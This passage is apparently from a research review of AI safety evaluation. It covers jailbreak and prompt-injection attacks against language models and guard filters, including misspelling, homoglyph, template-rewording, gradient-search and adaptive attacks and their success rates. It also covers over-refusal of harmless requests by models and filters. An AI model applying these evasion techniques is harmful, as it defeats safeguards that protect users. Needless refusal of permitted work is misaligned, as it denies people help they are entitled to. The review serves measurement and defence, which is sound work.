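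In the "political activities" category, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. The audit compared each of the ten requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time, which banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Answering would have clearly violated the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

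Most of the problems came from how the requests were worded. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, and answering "yes, tell me more about your campaign" breaks no rule. Some never mentioned politics, so a model could reasonably assume the "campaign" was for marketing. The seven borderline cases were unclear partly because the policy also banned "facilitating" political campaigning, which might include giving general advice. The one clear violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3, whose answers the auditors saw, refused it.

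Suppose a system refuses that one request and answers the other nine, and the judge counts every answer as a successful attack. The measured failure rate is 90%, but the share of the ten requests that actually got a policy-breaking answer is between 0% and 70%, depending on how one classifies the borderline cases.

More generally, let $h$ be the share of harmless items in the "harmful" set, and suppose the system answers all of them and the judge counts each answer as a failure. If the true failure rate on the harmful items is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

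$$h + (1-h)\alpha$$

With $h = 20\%$, a system that truly fails 5% of the time scores 24%, and one that fails 1% of the time scores 20.8%. The second system fails a fifth as often, but its score is only 3.2 percentage points lower. Worse, the easiest way to lower the score is to refuse harmless requests.

### Benchmarks of wrongly refused requests

Older sets of near-line requests have become too easy. The early set XSTest has 250 hand-written safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran it and several other public sets on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, counting a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest requests, too few to tell the models apart. On FalseReject, a newer set of 1,187 requests, they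 refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.

Those figures cover only refusals that the model wrote itself. Jordan separately counted requests that the provider's own filter stopped, which mattered a great deal for Anthropic's Opus 5. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that look dangerous, the filter stopped 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. Anyone who measured only the model's refusals would have missed about three quarters of the problem. The same mistake makes the system look weaker on harmful requests: on HarmBench, a standard harmful set, Opus 5 refused 59.7%, but the filter stopped a further 34.6%. (The sets' creators supplied the labels, so some refusals of "harmless" requests may be justified.)

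*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differ only in the target protein. The benign version targets an ordinary human protein, the borderline version targets one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version targets a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Another 15 requests, which every model ought to refuse, serve as a check. The team put the main 141 requests to 19 models five times each, and three judge models classified the answers.

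Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical requests. Three models failed to refuse even the check requests. To see who could tell the versions apart, the team used Youden's $J$, which here is

$$J = \text{refusal rate on dual-use requests} - \text{refusal rate on benign requests}$$

A system that refuses every request or none has $J = 0$. Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7's $J$ was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching dual-use requests.

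The matching is careful, but the labels depend on the target protein, not on the user's purpose. For example, a protein that binds tightly to a toxin might become an antidote. A high $J$ therefore means that a model separates the benchmark's tiers, which only roughly corresponds to separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Public prompts and new ones

Another weakness of public test sets is that developers can train on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of this in ten publicly available guard models. The test had 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public sources: 100 plain harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, 700 jailbreak prompts from existing collections, and 500 ordinary chat messages. The other 145 were new, and all but ten were meant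 to be harmful. Many of the new prompts presented the request as business or academic work. Each guard model judged each prompt once.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it got 91.0% of the public prompts right and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that buyers should rank guard models by how well they generalise, not by overall accuracy.

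However, the two sets differ in their share of harmless chat as well as in age. Harmless chat makes up 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one, so a guard model that lets nearly everything through will do much better on the public set even if it has memorised nothing. The last two columns below remove this effect. They are not in the paper but are calculated from its other figures, assuming each model was as accurate on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

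| Guard model | All public | All new | Gap (points) | Harmful public | Harmful new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 38% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
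| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |

(Young gives no gap for the tenth model, a community version of LlamaGuard that caught 4.5% of the harmful prompts.)

Qwen3Guard's drop is slightly larger after the correction. LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap shrinks from 26 points to about 3, because the model was bad at catching harmful prompts of either kind. The model that "generalised best" correctly classified about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and misclassified about a third of the harmless ones. Random guessing would also produce no generalisation gap, so the lack of one doesn't show that a model classifies prompts well. In 11.1% of its responses, this model answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it.

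Qwen3Guard may have done much worse on the new prompts because of contamination. The public prompts, or close copies of them, may have been in its training data, in which case the 91.0% partly measures memorization. Alternatively, the new prompts may simply have been harder. They came from the study itself, which may have favoured styles of attack that seemed likely to work. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate the two explanations.

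The public prompts offer some evidence for the rival explanation. Averaged over all ten models, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the plain JailbreakBench requests, depending on the category, and 55% and 57% on the two public jailbreak collections. Both kinds of prompt were public, so being public evidently isn't enough to make a prompt easy.

Plain public requests also tend to be easy to recognise as harmful from their wording. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined two of the most widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found them full of openly criminal vocabulary that a real attacker would avoid. When they rewrote the AdvBench requests without it, the average success rate across ten language models rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. They say the rewriting kept the harmful intent, though it sometimes changed the setting, so the new versions are disguised attacks as well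 as fairer test items. A large drop in refusals can therefore come from changes in wording, even if the model has not memorised any prompts.

(They also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another request in the set, so it carries much less information than its size suggests.)

Another possibility is that some of the new labels are wrong. Young's published examples of new attack prompts include a question about which household chemicals one should never mix and another about how a company would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Guard models lost marks for letting prompts like these through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, but they could all have been stricter than any sensible policy. If a third of the 135 prompts labelled harmful were harmless, a flawless guard model would score 69% on the new set.

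Even that many bad labels wouldn't explain a score of 33.8%. A buyer can fairly conclude that Qwen3Guard's public score greatly overstates how well it handles disguised requests. The evidence that it was trained on the test is much weaker.

### The same requests in altered wording

A cleaner test keeps the requests the same and changes only their form. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran such a test in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They tested 15 guards (13 dedicated guard models and two set-ups of a general model) on altered versions of 100 very unsafe prompts, and made most of the same changes to 100 safe prompts as a control.

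The unsafe prompts got past the guards 7% of the time on average in their original form, and 30% of the time when rewritten by hand in indirect language. Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for 56% of all guard-model downloads from the main public repository, missed 1% of the originals and 32% of the rewrites. When the key words contained one kind of spelling mistake, this model missed 6% to 13% of the prompts, depending on the kind. An attacker who could pick the best of five kinds for each prompt would get 20% through. Adding a single token (a word or piece of a word) chosen by an automated search got prompts past the 15 models 44.5% of the time on average.

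IBM's four Granite Guardian models stood out by missing at most 5% of the unsafe prompts, even with the most effective of the five kinds of spelling mistake. They had apparently learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of danger. They flagged 1% to 3% of the safe prompts in their original form, but 7% to 62% once the prompts contained spelling mistakes, and more than 90% when the researchers swapped letters for similar-looking characters. A test with only harmful prompts would have made these models look robust.

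The same study has better evidence of exposure to public attacks than Young's does. When the researchers placed the unsafe prompts inside a published attack template, the four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of them. However, three of the four also flagged at least 92% of the safe prompts in that template, so they were probably recognising the template. The researchers then reworded the template while keeping its logic. With the best of five versions for each prompt, the four models missed between 29% and 98% of the unsafe prompts. The 100 underlying requests were the same, so harder requests can't explain the increase.

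The rewording may still have made the attack itself stronger, since the reworded version also worked better against most of the other models, including some whose developers had reported no training on attacks. One of those went from missing 9% to missing 97%. A stronger attack wouldn't explain the flagged safe prompts, so they are the more convincing sign of exposure.

Bassani and Sanchez warn that good results on 100 blatant English prompts don't establish general robustness, although bad results can expose a weakness. They also tested the guards without connecting them to a model.

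### Keeping test items private

Contamination can invalidate a comparison even when the tester follows the same procedure both times. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark run on two versions of a system. The developers added the benchmark to the training data between the two runs, so the second score doesn't measure the same thing as the first.

The obvious defence is to keep the items secret. Gray Swan keeps benchmarks private, Young published only examples of the new prompts, and Bassani and Sanchez are withholding their materials until the weaknesses are substantially fixed. Secrecy also denies working attacks to people who would use them. But it prevents outsiders from checking the labels. The audit of the ten political requests was possible only because Chu and colleagues had published them, and nobody outside can do the same for Young's 145 prompts. Testing also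 makes the items less secret, because sending them to a company's hosted model gives that company a copy.

A tester can recover some of the lost trust by publishing the policy, the instructions for writing items and a random sample of the items. The sample has to be random because readers can't generalise from hand-picked examples. If readers check 30 requests drawn at random from a large private set and agree with every label, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 10% of the whole set is mislabelled. An independent reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could check the rest. The tester can also replace items regularly and publish the retired ones, so that outsiders can audit old scores without revealing the items in the next test.

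## Attackers used in tests, and the effort they need

The success rate for the same harmful requests can be near 0% or near 100%, depending on the attacker. A tester can send a fixed list of attacks, run a program that adapts its attacks to the system's responses, or recruit people to attack the system.

### Lists, programs and people

A static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks, takes the least effort. Someone writes or collects the attacks once, and each later run needs only one answer per attack. Anyone with the list can repeat the test, so it suits comparisons between versions of a product. For example, on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

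A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful over time, because developers fix the weaknesses they know about. OpenAI keeps a set of known prompt injections that arrive through connectors, which link a chatbot to services such as email. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 64.9% on this set, GPT-5.4 Thinking 99.8% and GPT-5.5 100%, so developers can no longer use it to compare good models. A perfect score shows that the system resists those particular attacks, but it doesn't limit how often new ones could succeed, because old attacks aren't a random sample of what an attacker will try next.

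An adaptive program works in a loop. It proposes some attacks, scores the responses, keeps the most promising attacks and writes new ones based on them. This takes dozens or hundreds of model calls per request, plus an engineer's time to fit the scoring to the defence. Other researchers can rerun the code, but two runs may end differently because each depends on chance. If the program fails, the tester learns only that one search method found nothing with one budget and one kind of feedback. (There are halfway designs too. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to schedule a fixed library of attacks under a limit on attempts.)

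Human attackers are expensive, and their results are the hardest to repeat. Their skill varies, and someone who has already broken a system can't attack it again as a newcomer. But people try things that nobody thought to build into a program. If enough skilled, well-informed and well-paid people work independently and all fail, that is stronger evidence that the system resists attack than a program's failure would be.

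### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of these methods. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Three add or rearrange instructions in the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know.

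The team attacked each defence with whichever method seemed most likely to work against it, and generally kept the benchmark from the defence's own paper. They checked every success by hand, because a program can learn to fool the scoring instead of the defence. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, one of the training defences, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a static test, and the adaptive search raised this to 96%. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, let through 71% of attacks.

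These headline figures depend on the model behind the defence. The table gives the team's results for two models on 80 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks. The static attack uses a single ready-made template, while the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
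|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested a new filter on that model with this attack would have measured a 0% success rate and could easily have credited the filter. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases on the same undefended model. Its success rate on GPT-5 Mini was below the headline figure of 90% against every defence, and Spotlighting seems to have helped. With 80 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

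PIGuard's resistance had a price. With it in place, Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, but this doesn't show that every kind of defence fails. They left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a system is bound to fail because the hostile text arrives too late to change the plan. However, these defences suit a limited range of tasks.

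For the human test, the team ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. The contest shared 29 scenarios with the automated search, which broke 20 of them (69%), while people broke them all.

The comparison favours people, as the researchers acknowledge. Up to several hundred participants tried each scenario, and it counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, while the program had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the program. So the contest shows that a large group with a cash incentive succeeds, but not that a typical human attacker beats a program.

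The contest's success rates per submission were far lower. Against MELON they ranged from 0.0% to 2.4%, depending on the model. These rates are a poor guide to a defence's strength, and some were higher with the defence than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organisers added PromptGuard. This may be partly because shorter attacks earned more points, which gave participants who had found a working attack good reason to submit shorter versions of it. Many of the successes could therefore be repeats of the same idea.

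### What the attackers knew, and what the defenders could reply

These attackers had several advantages that a real one would lack. When the search program attacked a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score. The attacker model in the reinforcement-learning tests received the methodology section of the paper describing the defence. Contest participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, although the organisers did not tell them which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Someone who plants a sentence in a supplier's contract usually has none of this information, and can't retry hundreds of times on the same employee.

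Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers these advantages to test whether the defences work, rather than how hard they are to break. They followed the security research convention of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. This is reasonable for public defences, since an attacker can download the filter and practise on a private copy. Successful searches also used far fewer queries than allowed, with medians from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence.

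The test may have broken some defences' assumptions. MELON, for example, relies on a hidden instruction that the attacker doesn't know. Even so, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence, compared with 95% with it.

A better objection is that the static rate comes from a single try and the adaptive rate from the best of up to 800. Chouldechova and colleagues raise the same objection to other jailbreak papers. The jump from 2% to 96% therefore combines the effect of adapting with the effect of trying many times. Separating them would take a control in which a non-adaptive attacker also gets 800 varied attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly gives attacks of the same type an equal number of queries when comparing them.

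*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing the defence. It compares attacks chosen for the risk they pose to the model alone with attacks chosen with the defence in mind, using the same selection budget. Taking the defence into account raised the remaining risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.57 to 0.87 on Google's Gemma 3 and from 0.48 to 0.64 on Gemma 4. Quadrupling the selection budget added less than 0.04 in every case. On Qwen 3.8, the risk stayed below 0.05 whichever way the attacks were chosen. Knowing the defence can therefore raise the risk much more than extra effort does, but on some models neither raises it much.

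A defence can be useful if it makes attacks harder, even if it doesn't stop them all. Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited" because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. PIGuard also raised the median number of queries on Gemini from 13 to 46 and left 29% of the cases unbroken. But a paper that defends its method this way should report how much harder the attack becomes, which a static success rate near zero doesn't measure.

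### Agents that read hostile material

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in two small open models working as agents. It tests seven existing defences, including several of those above. The static attacks were ready-made injections in 420 cases. For the adaptive attacks, six programs revised their injections based on what the agent did.

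For each defence, the researchers took the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across the defences, and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. The gap was smaller on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all had low attack success rates under static attack, but adaptive attacks against them succeeded up to 50% of the time.

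However, the two kinds of attack ran on different cases. Running all six programs on 420 cases would have cost too much, so the researchers chose 40 vulnerable ones for each model. Vulnerable cases are easier to break by any method, so some of the gap would have appeared even if the adaptive attacks were no better than the static ones. A fair comparison would need the static attacks' success rate on the same 40 cases. If an adaptive attack broke 20 of the 40, its success rate was 50%, but if none of the other 380 could be broken, its rate over all 420 would be 4.8%. The study shows that these defences can fail under adaptive attack, but not how often they would fail on ordinary cases.

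Comparing adaptive results with each other is safer. One of the six programs broke the undefended Qwen model 57.5% of the time, which would be 23 of 40 cases. A defended agent broken in 20 of 40 cases does hardly better, and the difference is well within sampling error.

He and colleagues also propose a defence, which trains the agent to check each action against the user's original task. Each of the six programs succeeded against it in fewer than 10% of cases. With 40 cases, that means at most three successes each, and the 95% interval for three in 40 reaches 20%. They deserve credit for attacking their own defence adaptively, but an outsider with a different method might succeed more often.

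One of their side experiments shows how an adaptive program can mislead its user. They trained a program to attack the Qwen model and rewarded it only for success. Its hundreds of successes came mostly from two templates. When the researchers trained the Qwen model to resist these attacks, its failure rate on a family of attacks not included in that training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Counting queries

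If a determined attacker can eventually break nearly every system, a success rate close to 100% doesn't separate strong systems from weak ones, but the work needed for the first success might. Security engineers have long rated locks and ciphers by this measure, which they call the work factor.

The simplest unit of attacker effort is the query, one message to the system under test. Queries are easy to count, and they matter to defenders, who can limit how many a user sends and investigate accounts that keep sending suspicious ones. But a query that a person spent an hour devising is not equivalent to one of a thousand sent by a script.

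Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries only for successful searches, which makes strong systems look weaker than they are. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting this median is 73.5, but the search succeeded in only 47% of cases, and the rest withstood all 800 queries. In the extreme, a system that broke in one case of a hundred, on the second query, would have a median of 2. The median should include every case, with each failed search counted as "more than 800" queries. If fewer than half of the cases broke, the report should give the median as more than 800.

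Some researchers combine success and effort in one score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) scores a successful attack 1 if it needed one query and less if it needed more, with a minimum of 0.8. Failed attacks score 0. The choice of minimum affects how attacks rank. An attack that always succeeds but always uses its whole query budget averages 0.8, so it ranks above one that succeeds on the first query 79% of the time and otherwise fails, though many attackers would prefer the second.

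### From ten minutes to seven hours

Working time is the natural unit for measuring human attackers' effort. The best-known figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI companies' safeguards. In the December talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that the AISI team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and had found one in every system it tested.

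However, the time the team needed to break a model rose from about 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two models released six months apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same figures and specifies that both attacks targeted biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The 10-minute attack was already public, while the 7-hour attack was new.

These figures come from two different systems, so they don't show that one product became 40 times as hard to break. The time needed also varied widely among systems of similar age. Davies gave 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and 5 hours for another's. On a single model, biological requests took about 5 hours and other harmful requests about 10 minutes. He attributed the gains to deliberate investment in safeguards. In data from a public contest, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and a measure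 of general capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness.

The figure of 40 deserves little weight. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and times to success vary widely if each figure comes from a single campaign and an attacker's chance of finding a way in stays the same from hour to hour. Under those assumptions, a measured ratio of 42 (420 minutes against 10) is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from 1.1 to about 1,600. The ratio of 30 between the two kinds of request would be compatible with a true ratio of 1, meaning no difference. The case for progress is stronger than these ratios suggest, because the earlier model fell to an attack that anyone could look up and the later one didn't.

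Davies said his team developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders made progress, so 7 hours of its later work was probably a stronger attack than 7 hours of its earlier work. If so, the figures understate how much the defenses improved.

AISI expects that a novice would take "far longer" than its experts to develop a comparable attack. Its testers can also have access that outsiders lack. In September 2025, OpenAI described giving them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that they could probe the others one at a time. Such access helps testers find weaknesses before release, but the time they take is not an estimate of how long a criminal would need.

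An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak also spends the time to a first success only once. They can then reuse the jailbreak in seconds or publish it, until the developer notices and blocks it. Seven hours is therefore a minor obstacle to a group that needs to do the work once, though it would be a serious one if every request took that long.

### Computing cost

For automated attacks, a tester can measure effort in arithmetic. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations of a neural network. The cost of running a model is approximately

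$$2 \times \text{number of parameters} \times \text{number of tokens}$$

A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs, to write 250 tokens. The researchers add up the operations of every model used in an attack, including any that write the attacks and the judge that checks each answer. This lets them compare very different methods on one scale.

For each limit $\lambda$ on the number of steps, they then calculate the share of requests broken, $\hat R(\lambda)$, and the average computation spent per request, $\bar C(\lambda)$. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. Their main summary is the spending at which the attack first breaks half of the requests:

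$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

Suppose each step costs 10 TFLOPs, and that of four requests one breaks at the first step, one at the second and two never. After two steps half are broken. The attacker has spent 10 TFLOPs on the first request and 20 on each of the others, so $C_{@0.5}$ is 17.5. (This is the average over all requests. The cost per *success* is twice as high, at 35.)

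Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three kinds of attack on ten open models, using 200 harmful requests and at most ten steps. The first, gradient search, uses a model's internal calculations to find text that weakens its refusals. In the second, another model rewrites the request after each failure. The third applies ready-made templates. The table gives $C_{@0.5}$ in TFLOPs for six of the models, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

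| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, after first stage of training to follow instructions | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
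| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

On the larger Qwen2.5 model, gradient search and templates have fairly similar success rates, 73% and 94%, but gradient search needs about 18 times as much effort to reach the halfway point. In the last two rows, extra safety training increased the effort needed for rewriting but greatly reduced it for gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks in natural language, which gradient search doesn't produce. On the safety-trained model, effort varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so a single figure for the whole model can hide a category that is much easier to attack. AISI's times also varied with the kind of request.

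"Not reached" means only that ten steps weren't enough. Nasr and colleagues note that this gradient search normally runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran ten steps and tested 128 candidates at each, for a total of 1,280 instead of 256,000. More computing doesn't always help, though. When they developed attacks by gradient search on a small open model and tried them on a larger one, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%.

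All of these attacks took little computing time. Gradient search took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. The other two took 9 to 18 seconds. Even if a defence made an attack take 20 times as long, almost anyone could still run it. The models were small, had no filters around them, and faced no attack designed for a particular defence, so these results don't represent a commercial product or the strongest attacker.

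Some of the differences come from how compute is counted. Every step of gradient search runs the target model more than a hundred times, so attacking a larger model takes more compute even if that model is no better at refusing. This accounts for part of the twentyfold rise between the two Qwen2.5 models. In template attacks, the judge uses most of the compute. By the researchers' formula and their stated average lengths, one template step against an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 36 TFLOPs, of which the judge uses 32. A real attacker could skip the judge and read the answer instead. The total for that one step is also more than the 9.2 TFLOPs they report for breaking half of the requests on the original Tulu model, so the absolute figures are less reliable than the broad differences between attacks.

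## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot for malicious software, and the chatbot replies "Sure, here it is" and writes a program that doesn't run. Whether this counts as a success depends on which question the judge answers:

- Did the system refuse? It didn't, so the attack succeeded.
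- Did the system give harmful content? It wrote what looks like malicious code, so most judges would say yes.
- Would the content help someone do harm? A broken program is little help, so probably not.

Researchers report the answer to any of these questions as an attack success rate. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of model judges, would have counted the broken program as a success, because they scored whether the model complied and ignored whether its answer was correct. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, was stricter. It required the answer to serve the attacker's original goal and be specific enough for an expert to check, though it didn't check the answer's accuracy.

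### Kinds of judge

String matching needs the least computation of any judge. A program looks for stock refusal phrases at the start of the answer and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The results are perfectly repeatable, but the method only tests for refusal, and does so badly. It can count an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful content as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" but gives no harmful content as a success.

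A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier receives a description of the harmful behaviour and the answer, and decides whether the answer is an instance of that behaviour. Ordinary toxicity filters are a poor substitute, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. They can flag abusive answers that don't help the attacker and miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded.

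Testers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. The simplest prompt asks for a single verdict, while a rubric breaks the decision into parts. For example, StrongReject checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. On 400 answers that included refusals, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongReject 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The judges that prompt a model for a single verdict did worse. JADES's developers built that set, but JADES also came first on the other set, which a rival judge's developers built.

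The rival's set shows why accuracy is a poor summary of a judge's performance. Only 73 of its 330 attacks succeeded, so a judge that called every attack a failure would be 78% accurate. The single-verdict judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but its other scores imply that 30 of the 85 attacks it counted as successes had failed.

For technical requests, testers often make a separate rubric for each one. Timm and colleagues had an unguarded model answer each request ten times, extracted the key information, and sorted it into harmful and harmless topics. They scored an answer by what fraction of the harmful elements it included. Cunningham and colleagues also graded with model-written rubrics, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards.

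Such rubrics let a program grade thousands of answers, but they measure coverage better than correctness. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) compared a rubric that counts technical terms with the judgments of chemical weapons experts on 120 pairs of answers. The rubric agreed with the experts on which answer was better in 75% of pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched them in 72%, a difference well within sampling error for 120 pairs. Having a model compare each answer with reference answers raised the agreement to 88%. When the researchers planted serious mistakes in good answers, the rubric caught 10.5% of them and the comparison with references caught 50.9%.

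They also made rubrics for harmless chemistry procedures that experts had vetted. The correct procedures contained about 40% of the expected terms, while answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 82%. A rubric built from a model's answers evidently gives higher scores to answers that resemble that model's.

Human experts can best judge whether an answer would help someone do harm, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. Timm and colleagues had pairs of experts rate how workable and how harmful some of their test requests were. The ratings for chemistry and explosives partly differed, though in most cases both experts gave at least a medium rating.

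### How judge errors change a measured rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, as before. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it counts as successes. A share $\alpha$ of the attacks really succeed, and the judge counts TPR of those. The other $1-\alpha$ fail, and the judge counts FPR of those too. Therefore

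$$\text{expected measured rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.03. Out of 1,000 attacks, 20 succeed, and the judge counts 18 of them. It also counts about 29 of the 980 failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 4.7%, and 62% of the counted successes are false. That share grows as the wrapper improves, because more of the attacks are failures that the judge might miscount, and even a perfect wrapper would have a measured success rate of 3%.

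Solving the equation for $\alpha$ gives a correction:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Here it gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.02, the true rate. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes TPR is higher than FPR, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

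The corrected success rate is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's errors. Suppose people label 200 attacks as failures, and the judge counted six of them as successes. The FPR estimate is 3%, but its 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. The corrected success rate is 3.8% at the lower end of that interval and negative at the upper end. A negative rate is impossible and means only that the data are compatible with no successes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate labelling effort that shortens the interval.

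When successes are rare, it is easier for people to read every answer the judge counted as a success, as Nasr and colleagues did. Reading the 47 in the example would remove all the false successes and leave 18. That count still omits the successes the judge missed, so the tester should divide it by the TPR, which gives 18 / 0.90 = 20.

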